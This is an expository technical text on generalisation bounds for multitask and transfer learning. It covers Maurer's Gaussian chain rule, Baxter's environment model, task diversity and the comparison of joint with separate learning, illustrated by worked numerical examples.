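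Slepian's lemma compares two Gaussian processes, which are families of jointly normal variables. Here the variables have mean zero, and each family has one variable for each index. Suppose that, for every pair of indices, the mean squared difference between the two variables is no larger in the first family than in the second. Then the expected maximum of the first family is no larger either. Diaconu (2025) states this version under its other name, the Sudakov-Fernique inequality, in *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes*.

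The contraction result follows at once. Let φ be any map between Euclidean spaces with Lipschitz constant L, and compare the variables ⟨γ, φ(y)⟩ with the variables L⟨γ′, y⟩, where γ′ is another normal vector. Their mean squared differences are ‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖² and L²‖y − y′‖², and the Lipschitz property makes the first no larger than the second. Slepian's lemma therefore gives

G(φ(Y)) ≤ L × G(Y).

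This version copes with functions of many features, but φ is still a single function chosen in advance.

### Maurer's chain rule

The chain rule allows φ to vary over a whole class F of L-Lipschitz functions. It uses two further quantities. D(Y) is the diameter of Y, the largest distance between two of its vectors. Q(F) measures how well differences between function values can fit noise, relative to the distance between the inputs:

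The quantity Q(F) is the supremum, over all pairs y ≠ y′, of E[sup_{f∈F} ⟨γ, f(y) − f(y′)⟩] / ‖y − y′‖, where the expectation is over the Gaussian vector γ.

For any fixed y₀ in Y, and with universal constants c₁ and c₂, Maurer proves that

G(F(Y)) ≤ c₁ L G(Y) + c₂ D(Y) Q(F) + G(F(y₀)).

The first term contains the complexity of the set Y, and the other two contain the complexity of the functions. In the example of y and −y, Y has only one member, so G(Y) and D(Y) are zero and the last term gives the exact answer. If F has only one member, Q(F) and the last term are zero, and the rule reduces to contraction, apart from the constant c₁.

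For each y, the proof defines the random variable X(y) as the largest value of ⟨γ, f(y)⟩ over the class. Moving from y′ to y raises X by at most the largest value of ⟨γ, f(y) − f(y′)⟩. The mean of this quantity is at most Q(F)‖y − y′‖, and the probability that it exceeds its mean by s or more is at most exp(−s²/(2L²‖y − y′‖²)). So, apart from the shift in the mean, X varies over Y much like a Gaussian process whose increments have standard deviation L‖y − y′‖. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem, a result on the maxima of random processes, then gives the term with G(Y), and the shift in the mean gives the term with D(Y)Q(F).

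Talagrand's theorem also introduces the large constants. Maurer calls them a major shortcoming and calls his result preliminary because of them. *A Gaussian Chain Rule Proof of the Banach Space Hanson Wright Bound* (2026) still states the chain rule with unspecified universal constants. However, the rule is no longer restricted to normal variables. No version for random signs was available when Maurer and colleagues wrote their paper, but *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (2023) supplies one. Its direct proof avoids the extra logarithmic factor that going through Gaussian averages would add.

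### The theorem and its proof

Let H(X) be the set of feature vectors that the representations in H produce on the training inputs. Each of these vectors lists K features for all nT examples. Let M be the length of the longest one, and let Q be Q(F) for a single task, where one predictor f acts on n examples. The loss takes values between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, and every f in F is L-Lipschitz. To keep the formula short, the theorem also assumes that H contains the zero map and that f(0) = 0. Maurer and colleagues then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictors with the lowest average training error satisfy

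excess risk ≤ c₁ L G(H(X)) / (nT) + c₂ Q M / (n√T) + √( 8 ln(4/δ) / (nT) ).

The proof starts from the Rademacher bound on the task-averaged risk. Replacing 2R̂ with its Gaussian counterpart gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all lists (h, f₁, …, f_T) at once,

average gap ≤ √(2π) × G(S)/(nT) + √( 9 ln(2/δ) / (2nT) ),

where S is the set of all vectors of nT losses that the lists can produce on the sample.

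The next step removes the loss. With the labels fixed, the map from the nT predictions to the nT losses is 1-Lipschitz, so by contraction G(S) is at most the Gaussian average of the predictions.

The predictions come from applying f₁, …, f_T to the vectors in H(X), so the chain rule applies. The joint map (f₁, …, f_T) is still L-Lipschitz because squared distances add over the examples. The diameter of H(X) is at most 2M. Choosing y₀ = 0 removes the last term of the chain rule, since every predictor maps zero to zero.

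It remains to bound Q for the joint map. Each task has its own predictor, fitted to its own noise, so the maximum for the joint map is the sum of T separate maxima. If the feature vectors of task t differ by a distance aₜ, its maximum has a mean of at most Q × aₜ, where Q is the single-task value. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a₁ + … + a_T is at most √T times the total distance √(a₁² + … + a_T²), so the value for the joint map is at most √T × Q. Dividing 2M × √T × Q by nT gives the second term of the theorem, with the factors 2 and √(2π) absorbed into c₂.

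The bound on excess risk follows as it does for a single task. It combines two probabilistic steps, each of which may fail with probability at most δ/2. The uniform bound limits the gap between the risk and the training error of the learned predictors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of the best predictors exceeds their risk by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2nT)). The confidence terms from the two steps sum to at most √(8 ln(4/δ)/(nT)).

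### How large the three terms are

For many classes, G(H(X)) grows like √(nT), so the first term is of order 1/√(nT). This term accounts for the error from learning the representation, and it vanishes as the number of tasks grows, even if n is small. The second term accounts for the error from fitting the task-specific predictors. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, M is at most √(nT) and the second term is at most c₂Q/√n, regardless of the number of tasks. The confidence term is usually small. For example, it is 0.019 when n = 100, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

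The second term can be much smaller if the features are specific, meaning close to zero on most inputs. If every representation in H gave a nonzero feature vector on only 1 per cent of the training inputs, M would be ten times smaller and so would the term. It isn't enough for the learned representation alone to have this property, because M is a maximum over all of H.

A network with one hidden layer shows how to calculate the terms. Feature k is φ(⟨dₖ, x⟩), where φ is a 1-Lipschitz activation function with φ(0) = 0, such as tanh, and the squared lengths of the K weight vectors dₖ add up to at most K. The task-specific predictors are linear with weight vectors of length at most B. Contraction removes φ, and the random walk from the linear proofs reappears, now with normal steps and one walk of nT steps for each feature. For inputs of length 1, G(H(X)) is then at most K√(nT). M is at most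 √(KnTλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the pooled inputs, and L and Q are both at most B. The bound becomes

excess risk ≤ c₁BK/√(nT) + c₂B√(Kλ/n) + the confidence term.

The table uses K = 5, d = 1,000, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, with inputs spread evenly over all dimensions and B = √d, so that predictions can be of size 1.

| Tasks | First term | Second term | Confidence term |
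|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 c₁ | 0.22 c₂ | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.6 c₁ | 0.22 c₂ | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 c₁ | 0.22 c₂ | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 c₁ | 0.22 c₂ | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 c₁ | 0.22 c₂ | 0.002 |

The coefficients of c₁ and c₂ are equal at T = Kd = 5,000, the number of weights in the representation. At 1,000 tasks, any c₁ above 2 makes the bound vacuous, and nobody has published a value for c₁. If φ is the identity, the trace-norm bound also applies. Ignoring constants, its first term is larger than that of the Gaussian-average bound when K is below ln(nT), which is 11.5 for 100,000 examples. The proof of the trace-norm bound does not carry over to nonlinear activations.

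For deeper networks, Maurer applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Each layer adds a term to the total, multiplied by c₁ and a Lipschitz constant for every layer above it. In a ten-layer network, the bottom layer's term is multiplied by c₁⁹, which would be 19,683 if c₁ were only 3. Maurer accepts that such constants rule out useful numerical predictions and draws only qualitative conclusions from the formula.

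### What the theorem requires

The assumptions on the loss are mild, since a different range or Lipschitz constant only rescales the bound. Classification again needs a margin-based substitute for the zero-one loss, and the squared loss satisfies them only if predictions and labels stay within a fixed range.

The task-specific predictors must be Lipschitz too, which for a linear final layer means that the length of its weight vector must be bounded. A Lipschitz constant alone doesn't ensure a useful bound, because Q must also stay moderate as n grows. The scale of the features doesn't affect the bound, since doubling all features and halving all final weights doubles G(H(X)) and M but halves L and Q.

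As in the earlier bounds, all nT examples must be independent and every task must have the same number of examples, n, but the tasks need not be related. The result also holds in the agnostic setting.

The excess-risk bound also requires an exact minimiser of the average training error. This is a serious restriction for a neural network, because the training problem is not convex and gradient methods may not reach the minimum. If the training error they reach exceeds the minimum by η, the bound grows by η, which is usually unknown.

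The uniform bound avoids this problem because it holds for all lists in the class at once, including the one at which training stops. If that list has an average training error of 0.08, its risk is at most 0.08 plus the complexity and confidence terms, even if a lower training error was possible. Maurer and colleagues consider the uniform bound of interest in its own right for this reason. In their experiments on half-spaces, training errors stayed below 0.1 and averaged less than 0.04, which they took as a sign that gradient descent had found a good but not optimal solution. The bound also holds under early stopping, as long as the final weights respect the limits that define H and F.

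### Comparison with covering numbers

Baxter's earlier proofs use covering numbers. The covering number of a class at radius ε is the smallest number of functions needed to come within ε of every function in the class. A proof can apply the union bound to these functions and then use the Lipschitz property of the loss to extend the result to the rest of the class. For a class with p parameters, the covering number typically grows like (1/ε)ᵖ, so p ln(1/ε) replaces ln N in the finite-class bound. Solving for the gap ε gives a gap of order √(p ln n / n) instead of √(p/n).

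A cover at one radius treats the errors of neighbouring functions as unrelated, which adds a factor of √(ln n) to the bound. This factor is 2.1 for 100 examples and 3.4 for 100,000. Using Slepian's lemma and Talagrand's theorem avoids it because they take all distances between functions into account.

Gaussian averages also allow inputs with infinitely many dimensions, as in kernel methods, which compare inputs through inner products in such a space. This is possible because the calculation for the hidden layer used only the lengths of the inputs and the eigenvalue λ. Covering all weight vectors of bounded length, by contrast, takes more functions as the dimension rises. Maurer and colleagues also say they do not see how Baxter's method would handle a limit on the trace norm.

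Covering numbers have some advantages over Gaussian averages. Baxter's framework, which uses covering numbers, includes families of hypothesis spaces that no shared feature map can describe. In the realisable case, covering numbers also lead fairly easily to bounds of order ln(n)/n, which is 0.046 at n = 100, compared with 0.1 for 1/√n. Maurer and colleagues concede that such rates would be harder to obtain with their techniques. Watkins and colleagues later obtained similar optimistic rates with local Rademacher averages, under stronger assumptions on the loss and the tasks.

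### A chain rule with explicit constants

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove another chain rule, in which every constant has a value. Let g(H) be G(H(X))/(nT). Let g(F) be the largest Gaussian average of F, divided by n, on the feature vectors that any h in H produces from one task's inputs. The Gaussian average of the predictions, divided by nT, is then at most

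4D/(nT)² + 128 ln(nT) × [L g(H) + g(F)],

where D is the largest root-mean-square difference between the predictions of two lists.

The proof converts Gaussian averages to covering numbers and then back. Dudley's entropy integral bounds a Gaussian average by integrating the square root of the logarithm of the covering number over all radii u. The proof covers the composed class by combining a cover of H with one cover of F for each task. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore the one for H plus T times the one for F, the same sum as in the finite-class bound. Sudakov's inequality then limits each square root to a multiple of a Gaussian average divided by u. Integrating 1/u from D/(nT)² to D gives the logarithmic factor, 2 ln(nT).

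The printed constant of 128 appears to be too small by a factor of 2. Dudley's integral contributes a factor of 32, Sudakov's inequality contributes 2, and splitting the radius equally between H and F contributes another 2. Their product is 128, where the proof has 64, so the final constant should be 256. This does not affect the paper's main bound for the training tasks, which multiplies the chain rule by 16L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and has an overall constant of 4096L = 16L × 256.

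Explicit constants let us check whether the bound is vacuous. For linear predictors with weights and features of length at most 1, the standard estimate of g(F) is 1/√n. With L = 1 and 1,000 tasks, the term 4096 ln(nT)/√n falls below 1 only when each task has about 15 billion examples. Inserting the corrected chain rule directly into the uniform bound reduces the constant from 4096 to √(2π) × 256, or about 640, but each task still needs about 290 million examples for the term to fall below 1.

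Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that Maurer's rule has tighter logarithmic factors, but they object that Q is not an ordinary Gaussian average and that it is unclear in general how to bound it well. This matters in one of their applications, where the representation is a single feature ⟨b, x⟩ and each task applies its own non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz function with values between 0 and 1. For this class, g(F) shrinks like 1/√n, so the task-specific term in their rule goes to zero as n grows.

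Q, by contrast, is at least about 0.4√n. Suppose we shift each of n well-separated feature values by a tiny amount ε. A function in the class can rise by ε across any of these intervals and stay flat across the others, so some function rises exactly where the noise variable is positive. The resulting sum has mean about 0.4nε, and dividing by the length of the shift, ε√n, gives the bound. The factor √n cancels the 1/√n in the second term of Maurer and colleagues' theorem, so that term does not shrink with more examples. For linear predictors, where Q is at most B, their theorem gives the better rate.

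The main results of Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the classes contain the true representation and predictors and that all tasks share an input distribution. The chain rule requires neither assumption.

### A bound for conditional mean operators

A conditional mean operator takes a function of an uncertain outcome and returns the function's expected value for each input. For example, if the function is 1 when tomorrow's temperature is below zero and 0 otherwise, the operator returns the probability of frost as a function of today's weather. In *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, each task is to estimate one such operator. Neural networks compute K functions of the input and K functions of the outcome. All tasks share these functions, but each task has its own K × K matrix connecting the two sets.

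The target is the average squared error of the estimated operators, in the Hilbert-Schmidt norm. With high probability it exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most the order of

√K × (complexity of the input functions + complexity of the outcome functions)/√(nT) + K/√n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the networks' outputs and the matrices. The complexities are Gaussian averages of the two classes of networks. The second term is what one would expect from fitting a matrix with K² entries to n observations. The training loss pairs each input with the outcomes of other observations from the same task, so its terms are not independent and the symmetrisation argument does not apply to it directly.

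In this form, the bound gives a rate but no numerical guarantee. One of the paper's applications is to simulated plasma turbulence, where K is 128 and each task has 4,093 observations, so K/√n is 2.0 before any constants are included.

In experiments with 100 tasks of 400 observations each, joint training nevertheless gave more accurate estimates of the distributions than training the same kind of model separately for each task. It reduced the error by between 8 and 53 per cent on four families of synthetic data, with the largest reduction on the family with skewed distributions. Even on that family, a classical kernel-smoothing method that treated each task separately had a slightly lower error than joint training, 0.064 against 0.070.

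## Extending the guarantee to tasks not yet seen

The bounds so far cover only the tasks the learner trained on. Reusing the representation h on future tasks requires a different guarantee, one that depends on how those tasks relate to the training tasks.

### Environments and the risk of a representation

Baxter links old and new tasks by assuming that both come from the same environment, a distribution over tasks. The training data consist of T tasks drawn independently from the environment and n examples drawn independently from each task. For the photo service, this means that next year's users must be statistically like this year's, an assumption that may fail if the service opens in another country.

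There are two ways to score a representation h on future tasks. Baxter uses the best-case risk of h, which is the lowest risk that any task-specific predictor can reach on a task with the features of h, averaged over the environment. Maurer and colleagues also account for having to learn the predictor from n examples. They draw a task and n examples of it, choose the f in F with the lowest training error, and measure the loss of f(h(x)) on a fresh example. The average over these draws is the risk of h after training, and it is never below the best-case risk.

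### Baxter's requirements on tasks and on examples

In a finite class it is easy to see why the number of tasks matters separately. Fix a representation h, and let rₜ be the lowest risk attainable with h on training task t. The numbers r₁, …, r_T are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the best-case risk as their common mean. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the |H| representations give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

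best-case risk ≤ average of r₁, …, r_T + √( [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / (2T) ).

The learner does not know rₜ, but rₜ is at most the risk of fₜ(h(x)) on task t, so the finite-class multitask bound also limits the average of rₜ over the tasks. The best-case risk therefore exceeds the average training error by at most the sum of two gaps. The table gives both gaps for the earlier example of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ representations, 2¹⁰ task-specific predictors and 500 examples per task, with δ = 0.05 split equally between the two gaps.

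| Tasks | Gap on the training tasks | Additional gap for future tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With a hundred tasks, the bound is useful for those tasks but vacuous for future ones. More examples per task would reduce only the values in the middle column.

Baxter's Theorem 2 extends this to infinite classes with covering numbers. It treats each hypothesis space in the family as a function that assigns to every task the lowest risk attainable in that space. Let C\* be the covering number of these functions, and let C_T be the covering number of the average losses of T predictors taken from one common space, both at radius ε/32 and in the worst case over distributions. If

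T ≥ (256/ε²) × ln(8C\*/δ) and n ≥ (256/(Tε²)) × ln(8C_T/δ),

and both T and n are at least 64/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis space in the family has a best-case risk of at most its average training error plus ε. The training error here is the lowest that the space allows on each task's sample.

The theorem's constants are large. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 130,000 tasks, even if the family contains only one hypothesis space to choose from. It also requires 6,400 examples of each task, however many tasks there are.

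Because the guarantee covers the average over the environment, the learner may still do badly on some future tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of such tasks. The probability that a new task has a best-case risk of γ or more is at most the bound on the average divided by γ. If that bound, the training error plus ε, is 0.1, at most one in five new tasks can have a best-case risk of 0.5 or more.

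For neural network features with W bounded weights and K outputs, the requirements become, up to constants and the terms for confidence,

T ≥ (W/ε²) ln(1/ε) and n ≥ ((K + W/T)/ε²) ln(1/ε).

Once T is of order W, the second condition requires only about K examples per task, the same order as if the features were known in advance. The first condition is harder to meet, because a network with a million weights would need at least on the order of a million tasks.

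Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are necessary, and cites a 1998 experiment with Bartlett as evidence that they may not be. They trained neural network features on 400 Japanese characters, then used them to classify about 2,600 characters not used in training. The features worked on these new characters even though they contained several hundred thousand weights, hundreds of times the number of training tasks. Baxter suspects that the analysis is loose because the number of tasks it requires does not depend on the size of the class of task-specific predictors. The experiment covers only one favourable environment, though, while the theorem has to hold for all environments.

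### Why more examples per task may not help

Maurer and colleagues bound the risk after training. Their Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of their theorem for the training tasks and adds that the tasks come from an environment. It compares the learned representation with the lowest best-case risk in H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk on a future task ≤ √(2π) L G(H(X)) / (T√n) + √(2π) Q′M′/√n + √( 8 ln(4/δ) / T ).

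Here M′ is the largest root-mean-square length of the feature vectors that any h in H produces on inputs from the environment. Q′ resembles Q and is also at most B for linear predictors whose weight vectors have length at most B. The second term accounts for the error from fitting a predictor to the n examples of the new task.

The first term has √n in the denominator, whereas the bound for the training tasks has n. For many classes G(H(X)) grows like √(nT), so n cancels and the term falls only as 1/√T.

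The proof treats a task's whole sample as one data point, whose loss is the lowest training error achievable on that sample with h. If the sample's feature vectors move by a total distance a, this loss changes by at most La/√n. By contraction, the Gaussian average of the losses is therefore at most L G(H(X))/√n, and dividing by the number of data points, T, gives the first term. Because the minimum over f is already inside the loss, the proof needs no chain rule, and all the constants are explicit.

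For five linear features in 1,000 dimensions, with evenly spread unit-length inputs, n = 100, B = √d and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is at most 396/√T and its second is 0.56. The total drops below 1 at about 840,000 tasks. Raising n to 10,000 cuts the second term to 0.056 and leaves the first unchanged.

Maurer and colleagues explain the cancellation with an extreme environment, in which every task consists of a single input with a single label. All n examples of a task are then copies of the same pair, so the extra copies add no information. Suppose also that F contains only one function, so that h alone determines the prediction. Learning h from T such tasks is then ordinary learning from T examples. In general, no method can beat an excess risk of order 1/√T in that setting, or 1/T in the realisable case.

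The example depends on the restriction on F, because a final layer with an adjustable constant could fit any single label whatever the features, making the tasks trivial. The example therefore rules out a better rate that holds for all environments and all pairs of classes, but a particular pair may need fewer tasks.

Tripuraneni and colleagues object that most applications of transfer learning have few training tasks with many examples each. A bound that does not tighten as the number of examples per task grows cannot explain why transfer works in these applications.

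### Diverse tasks in place of random ones

Later work replaces the assumption that tasks are drawn at random with task diversity, the condition that the training tasks together use every shared feature.

A small linear example shows what happens otherwise. Let the inputs have three independent coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ with mean 0 and variance 1. The true representation consists of the features x₁ and x₂, but every training task has labels of the form y = aₜx₁. The features x₁ and x₃ also fit all these tasks perfectly, so even unlimited data from any number of such tasks cannot determine whether the second feature should be x₂ or x₃. If the learner picks x₃ and the next task is y = x₂, the best prediction from x₁ and x₃ is the constant 0. Its expected squared error is 1, the same as with no features.

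Training tasks can be more or less diverse. Suppose half of them are y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the other half are y = x₁ − 0.1x₂. Picking x₃ instead of x₂ for the representation now adds an average squared error of only 0.01 on the training tasks, but the error it adds on the new task y = x₂ is 1, a hundred times larger.

Tripuraneni and colleagues use this ratio to define task diversity. The training tasks are diverse with parameter ν if, for every alternative to the true representation, the excess risk on the worst new task is at most 1/ν times the average excess risk on the training tasks, plus a small additive term. Each task's excess risk is measured using its best predictor on the alternative features. In the example, ν is 0.01 for new tasks with weight vectors of length at most 1. It would be 0.5 if half the training tasks were y = x₁ and half y = x₂. For K linear features and training weight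 vectors of length 1, ν is at most about 1/K, reaching this when the vectors spread evenly over all K directions. If the vectors do not span the K-dimensional feature space, ν is zero.

Besides diversity, their theorem needs the common input distribution and well-chosen classes mentioned earlier, and a bounded Lipschitz loss. Write m for the number of examples of the new task. For logistic regression on K linear features, the excess risk on the new task is then at most of order

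(1/ν) × [ √(K²d/(nT)) + √(K/n) ] + √(K/m),

apart from logarithmic factors. Both terms in the brackets now fall as n grows, even if T stays fixed.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtain a faster rate for the squared loss. In their main linear result, each label is a linear function of the K shared features plus normal noise of variance σ². They make three assumptions about how the training tasks cover the new one:

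- The weight vectors of the training tasks spread over all K directions of the feature space to a similar degree.
- In every direction, the inputs of the training tasks have at least c times the variance of the new task's inputs, for some c > 0. The input distributions may otherwise differ.
- The weight vector of the new task is random and does not strongly favour any direction.

The average excess risk on the new task is then at most of order

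σ² × [ Kd ln(κn)/(cnT) + (K + ln(1/δ))/m ],

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the training inputs in any direction. The representation has about Kd weights, and all nT training examples help to determine them.

For example, suppose d = 1,000, K = 5 and c = 1, with 100 training tasks of 10,000 examples each and a new task with 50 examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are 0.005σ² and 0.1σ². Learning the new task alone would give a rate of dσ²/m = 20σ², because 50 examples cannot determine 1,000 weights. Doubling the number of examples per training task halves the first term.

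The single-pair environment violates the assumptions behind these results, so it does not contradict them. Its tasks do not share an input distribution, and the inputs within each task do not vary. Random tasks can still be diverse. Both papers note that weight vectors drawn independently from a normal distribution with similar variance in all directions satisfy the diversity condition with high probability.

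Du and colleagues can also drop the assumption that the new task is random. The first term then grows by a factor of K, and the bound gains a term of order K²σ²/(cn) that does not shrink as T grows.

A more serious restriction is the number of examples required per training task. Both linear theorems require n to exceed a constant multiple of d, so each training task has enough data to be learned separately. Only the new task may be short of data. This assumption suits a network trained on a few large image collections and then adapted to a small one, but not a photo service where each user has a few dozen pictures.

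Du and colleagues also prove a version that limits the norm of the weights instead of the number of features. They assume that the new task's weight vector is normally distributed with the same second moments as the training tasks' weight vectors, so the new task relies mainly on directions that the training tasks used. The main term for the representation falls as 1/√(nT). A remainder they call lower-order contains the trace of the input covariance divided by n, which is d/n for d coordinates of variance 1. This remainder, too, is small only if n is well above d.

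Outside linear models, diversity can be weak. For the earlier example of a single linear feature with a non-decreasing function for each task, Tripuraneni and colleagues show only that ν is at least 1/T for new functions close to a weighted average of the training functions. With ν = 1/T, one term of the bound is of order T/√n, so if the number of tasks doubles, keeping that term constant requires four times as many examples per task. However, they point out that the set of new tasks the guarantee covers also grows with T.

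Wang and colleagues don't require diverse tasks at the outset, because their learner can revise its representation. Tasks arrive one at a time, possibly in an order chosen by an adversary. For each task, the learner fits a predictor on its current features to a small sample and checks whether the error is close to the lowest possible. If it isn't, the learner collects more data and retrains the representation jointly on this task and earlier ones that failed the check. In the three-coordinate example, the task y = x₂ would fail the check and reveal the mistake.

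A quantity that Wang and colleagues call the task-eluder dimension limits the number of failures. It is essentially the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which each reveals something new about the representation. The learner must be given the lowest possible risk of each task. If it is given only an upper limit on that risk, the guarantee is relative to that limit.

### Learning a representation from K + 2 examples per task

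Aliakbarpour and colleagues study the opposite situation, with many tasks and very little data for each. The tasks are binary classification problems drawn from an environment. The representation is a linear map to K features, and each task-specific predictor is a half-space in the feature space. They assume that the problem is realisable, meaning that one representation allows perfect classification on every task, but they assume nothing else about the distributions. They ask how many examples per task the learner needs to find a representation with a best-case risk of at most ε.

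The minimum number of examples per task is exactly K + 2. Half-spaces in K dimensions have VC dimension K + 1 and can fit any labelling of K + 1 points in general position. With K + 1 examples per task, practically every representation therefore allows a perfect fit, and there is no way to choose between them from the data without a further assumption such as a large margin. Half-spaces cannot fit some labellings of K + 2 points. If K = 1, for instance, a half-space is a cut-off on a line, and no cut-off can fit three points labelled plus, minus, plus in that order.

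The learner picks the representation that minimises the fraction of training tasks whose samples no half-space can fit. In the realisable case, this fraction is zero for the true representation. The proof has to show that a bad representation would produce samples that no half-space can fit on enough of the training tasks.

This is easiest to see when there is one feature and every task labels the inputs above its own cut-off as positive. Two examples per task are then enough, because no cut-off fits a pair in which the negative example scores higher than the positive one. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that if the best cut-off for a task has an error rate of e, a random pair from that task is impossible to fit with probability at least e². At an error rate of 0.1, that is at least one pair in a hundred on average. On the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks are therefore enough to find a good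 feature.

For half-spaces in K dimensions, the argument is a thought experiment. Suppose the best half-space on the features of h has an error rate of e on some task. Then, with probability at least one half, no half-space on these features would fit a large sample of N examples, where N is of order (K/e) ln(1/e). By a classical duality argument, any sample that cannot be fitted contains a subset of at most K + 2 examples that cannot be fitted either. The learner's K + 2 examples are like a random subset of the large sample, so they have some chance of including that smaller subset. This chance is at least (ce/ln(1/e)) to the power K + 2, for some constant c > 0.

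Because the chance is so small, the learner needs a great many tasks. The theorem asks for

T = dK² × O( ln(1/ε)/ε )^(K+2).

This formula grows linearly with the input dimension d but exponentially with the number of features K. For d = 1,000, K = 5 and ε = 0.1, the product dK²/ε^(K+2) is 2.5 × 10¹¹ before including any logarithms or constants, and each additional feature multiplies it by more than ten. The formula is an upper limit on the number of tasks needed, whereas the minimum of K + 2 examples per task is exact.

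The method also depends on realisability. If some labels are wrong, even the true representation leaves samples that no half-space can fit, so the fraction of such samples is no longer a reliable measure of a representation's quality.

### A good representation without a good classifier

K + 2 examples per task can be enough to learn an excellent representation, but they are far too few to train an accurate classifier for any one task. In the realisable case, doing well on the training tasks requires at least on the order of K/ε examples per task, even when the right features are known. Adapting the learned representation to a new task requires about K/ε² examples, because the learned features may not separate its classes perfectly. With K = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the learner needs 7 examples per task to learn the representation, 50 to solve a training task and 500 to adapt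 to a new one.

Conversely, in the three-coordinate example, the features x₁ and x₃ were enough to solve every training task perfectly but were useless for y = x₂. Low error on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence that a representation will work on new tasks, unless the training tasks are numerous or diverse.

The exponential dependence on K disappears with more data per task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that when the number of samples per task, n, is of order K ln(1/ε)/ε², about dK²/ε⁴ tasks suffice up to logarithmic factors, even in the agnostic case.

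On the order of d tasks are enough if the learner does not have to commit to one representation. It stores all the training data and, whenever a new task arrives, trains jointly on all T + 1 samples and keeps the classifier for the new task. Because all the tasks come from the same environment, the new one is interchangeable with the others, and its expected error equals the expected average error across all T + 1 tasks. A guarantee for the training tasks therefore also applies to the new task.

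This method also avoids the 1/√T limit, which applies to representations fixed before the new task arrives. In the single-pair environment, the joint training includes the only pair on which the learner will be tested. However, the method requires a full round of training for each new task, and its guarantee is weaker in one respect. It controls the expected excess risk, and converting this into a high-probability statement with Markov's inequality gives a looser bound. If the multitask learner has an excess risk of at most ε, with a failure probability of at most ε, the excess risk on new tasks is at most 20ε with probability 0.9.

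## Checking whether joint learning beats separate learning

The comparisons so far have mostly set an upper bound for joint learning against an upper bound for separate learning, such as 0.042B against 0.1B in 1,000 dimensions. They show which method has the better guarantee, but not which has the lower error. If the upper bounds are 0.3 for joint learning and 0.5 for separate learning, the true errors could still be 0.25 and 0.05, because an upper bound can be far above the true error. To prove that joint learning is better, we need to show that its upper bound is below a lower bound for separate learning, which is an error that separate learners cannot avoid.

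The lower bound B/√(2n) from the section on linear predictors does not serve this purpose, because it bounds the Rademacher average, which is only part of an upper bound on risk.

### Comparisons that rest on upper bounds

In a recent example from linear regression, Ding, Du and Fang (2026) prove in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* that their joint algorithm estimates the tasks' weight vectors with an average squared error of order dK/(nT), up to logarithms and the noise variance. They call this strictly lower than the d/n of separate learning when T > K. Both rates are upper bounds, so the comparison also needs a lower bound for separate learning. Classical theory provides one, since no method improves on the order d/n for a single regression task with an unrestricted weight vector. The conclusion therefore holds up to logarithms and constants. Ding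 and colleagues also list a lower bound of order dK/(nT), but it applies to joint learning, so it limits only how much better a joint method could become.

An upper bound can grow with the number of tasks even when the attainable error does not. In *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) consider T regression tasks, of which all but one have the weight vector e₁ and the last has e₂. The learner has to estimate the plane that contains both vectors, and the error is measured as the sine of an angle. Earlier upper bounds on this error are of order √(dT/n). With d = 100 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, they reach 1 at a hundred tasks, which is the largest possible sine, so they guarantee nothing about the estimate. The attainable error is of order √(d/n), or 0.1, as long as T is at most of order n.

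The same paper shows how to establish that a method is worse. Its estimator rescales the tasks' least-squares solutions before combining them. Cai and colleagues justify this step by constructing an example rather than by comparing bounds. In the example, the estimator without rescaling remains biased however many tasks there are.

Another option is to calculate performance exactly. Couillet does this for a joint version of the least-squares support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted with squared loss, in the limit where the dimension and the sample size grow together. The standard joint method turns out to be strongly biased, and separate training can beat it even when the tasks are quite similar.

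Maurer and colleagues also begin by comparing two upper bounds. In the limit of many tasks, the ratio of these bounds is √(K/d), as it is for the trace-norm bound. They then make the comparison rigorous for one classification problem.

### An upper bound for half-spaces in a shared subspace

The inputs in this problem are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Task t has a unit normal vector uₜ, and the label of x is +1 if ⟨uₜ, x⟩ is positive and −1 otherwise. There is no label noise. All the normal vectors lie in one K-dimensional subspace, which the learner does not know.

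The representation takes the inner products of x with K perpendicular unit vectors d₁, …, d_K, and each task-specific predictor is linear with a weight vector of length at most B. This is the earlier network with one hidden layer, without its activation function. The estimates used there, which are Lemma 3 of the paper, carry over with λ = 1/d, and the theorem for the training tasks becomes Theorem 4:

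excess risk ≤ c₁BK/√(nT) + c₂B√(K/(dn)) + √( 8 ln(4/δ)/(nT) ).

The factor K in the first term comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which contributes one √K for the K vectors dₖ and another for the K random walks of noise. Since c₁ and c₂ have no known values, this theorem cannot support a numerical comparison. The theorem for future tasks has explicit constants and becomes Theorem 5:

excess risk on a future task ≤ √(2π) × B × [ K/√T + √(K/(dn)) ] + √( 8 ln(4/δ)/T ).

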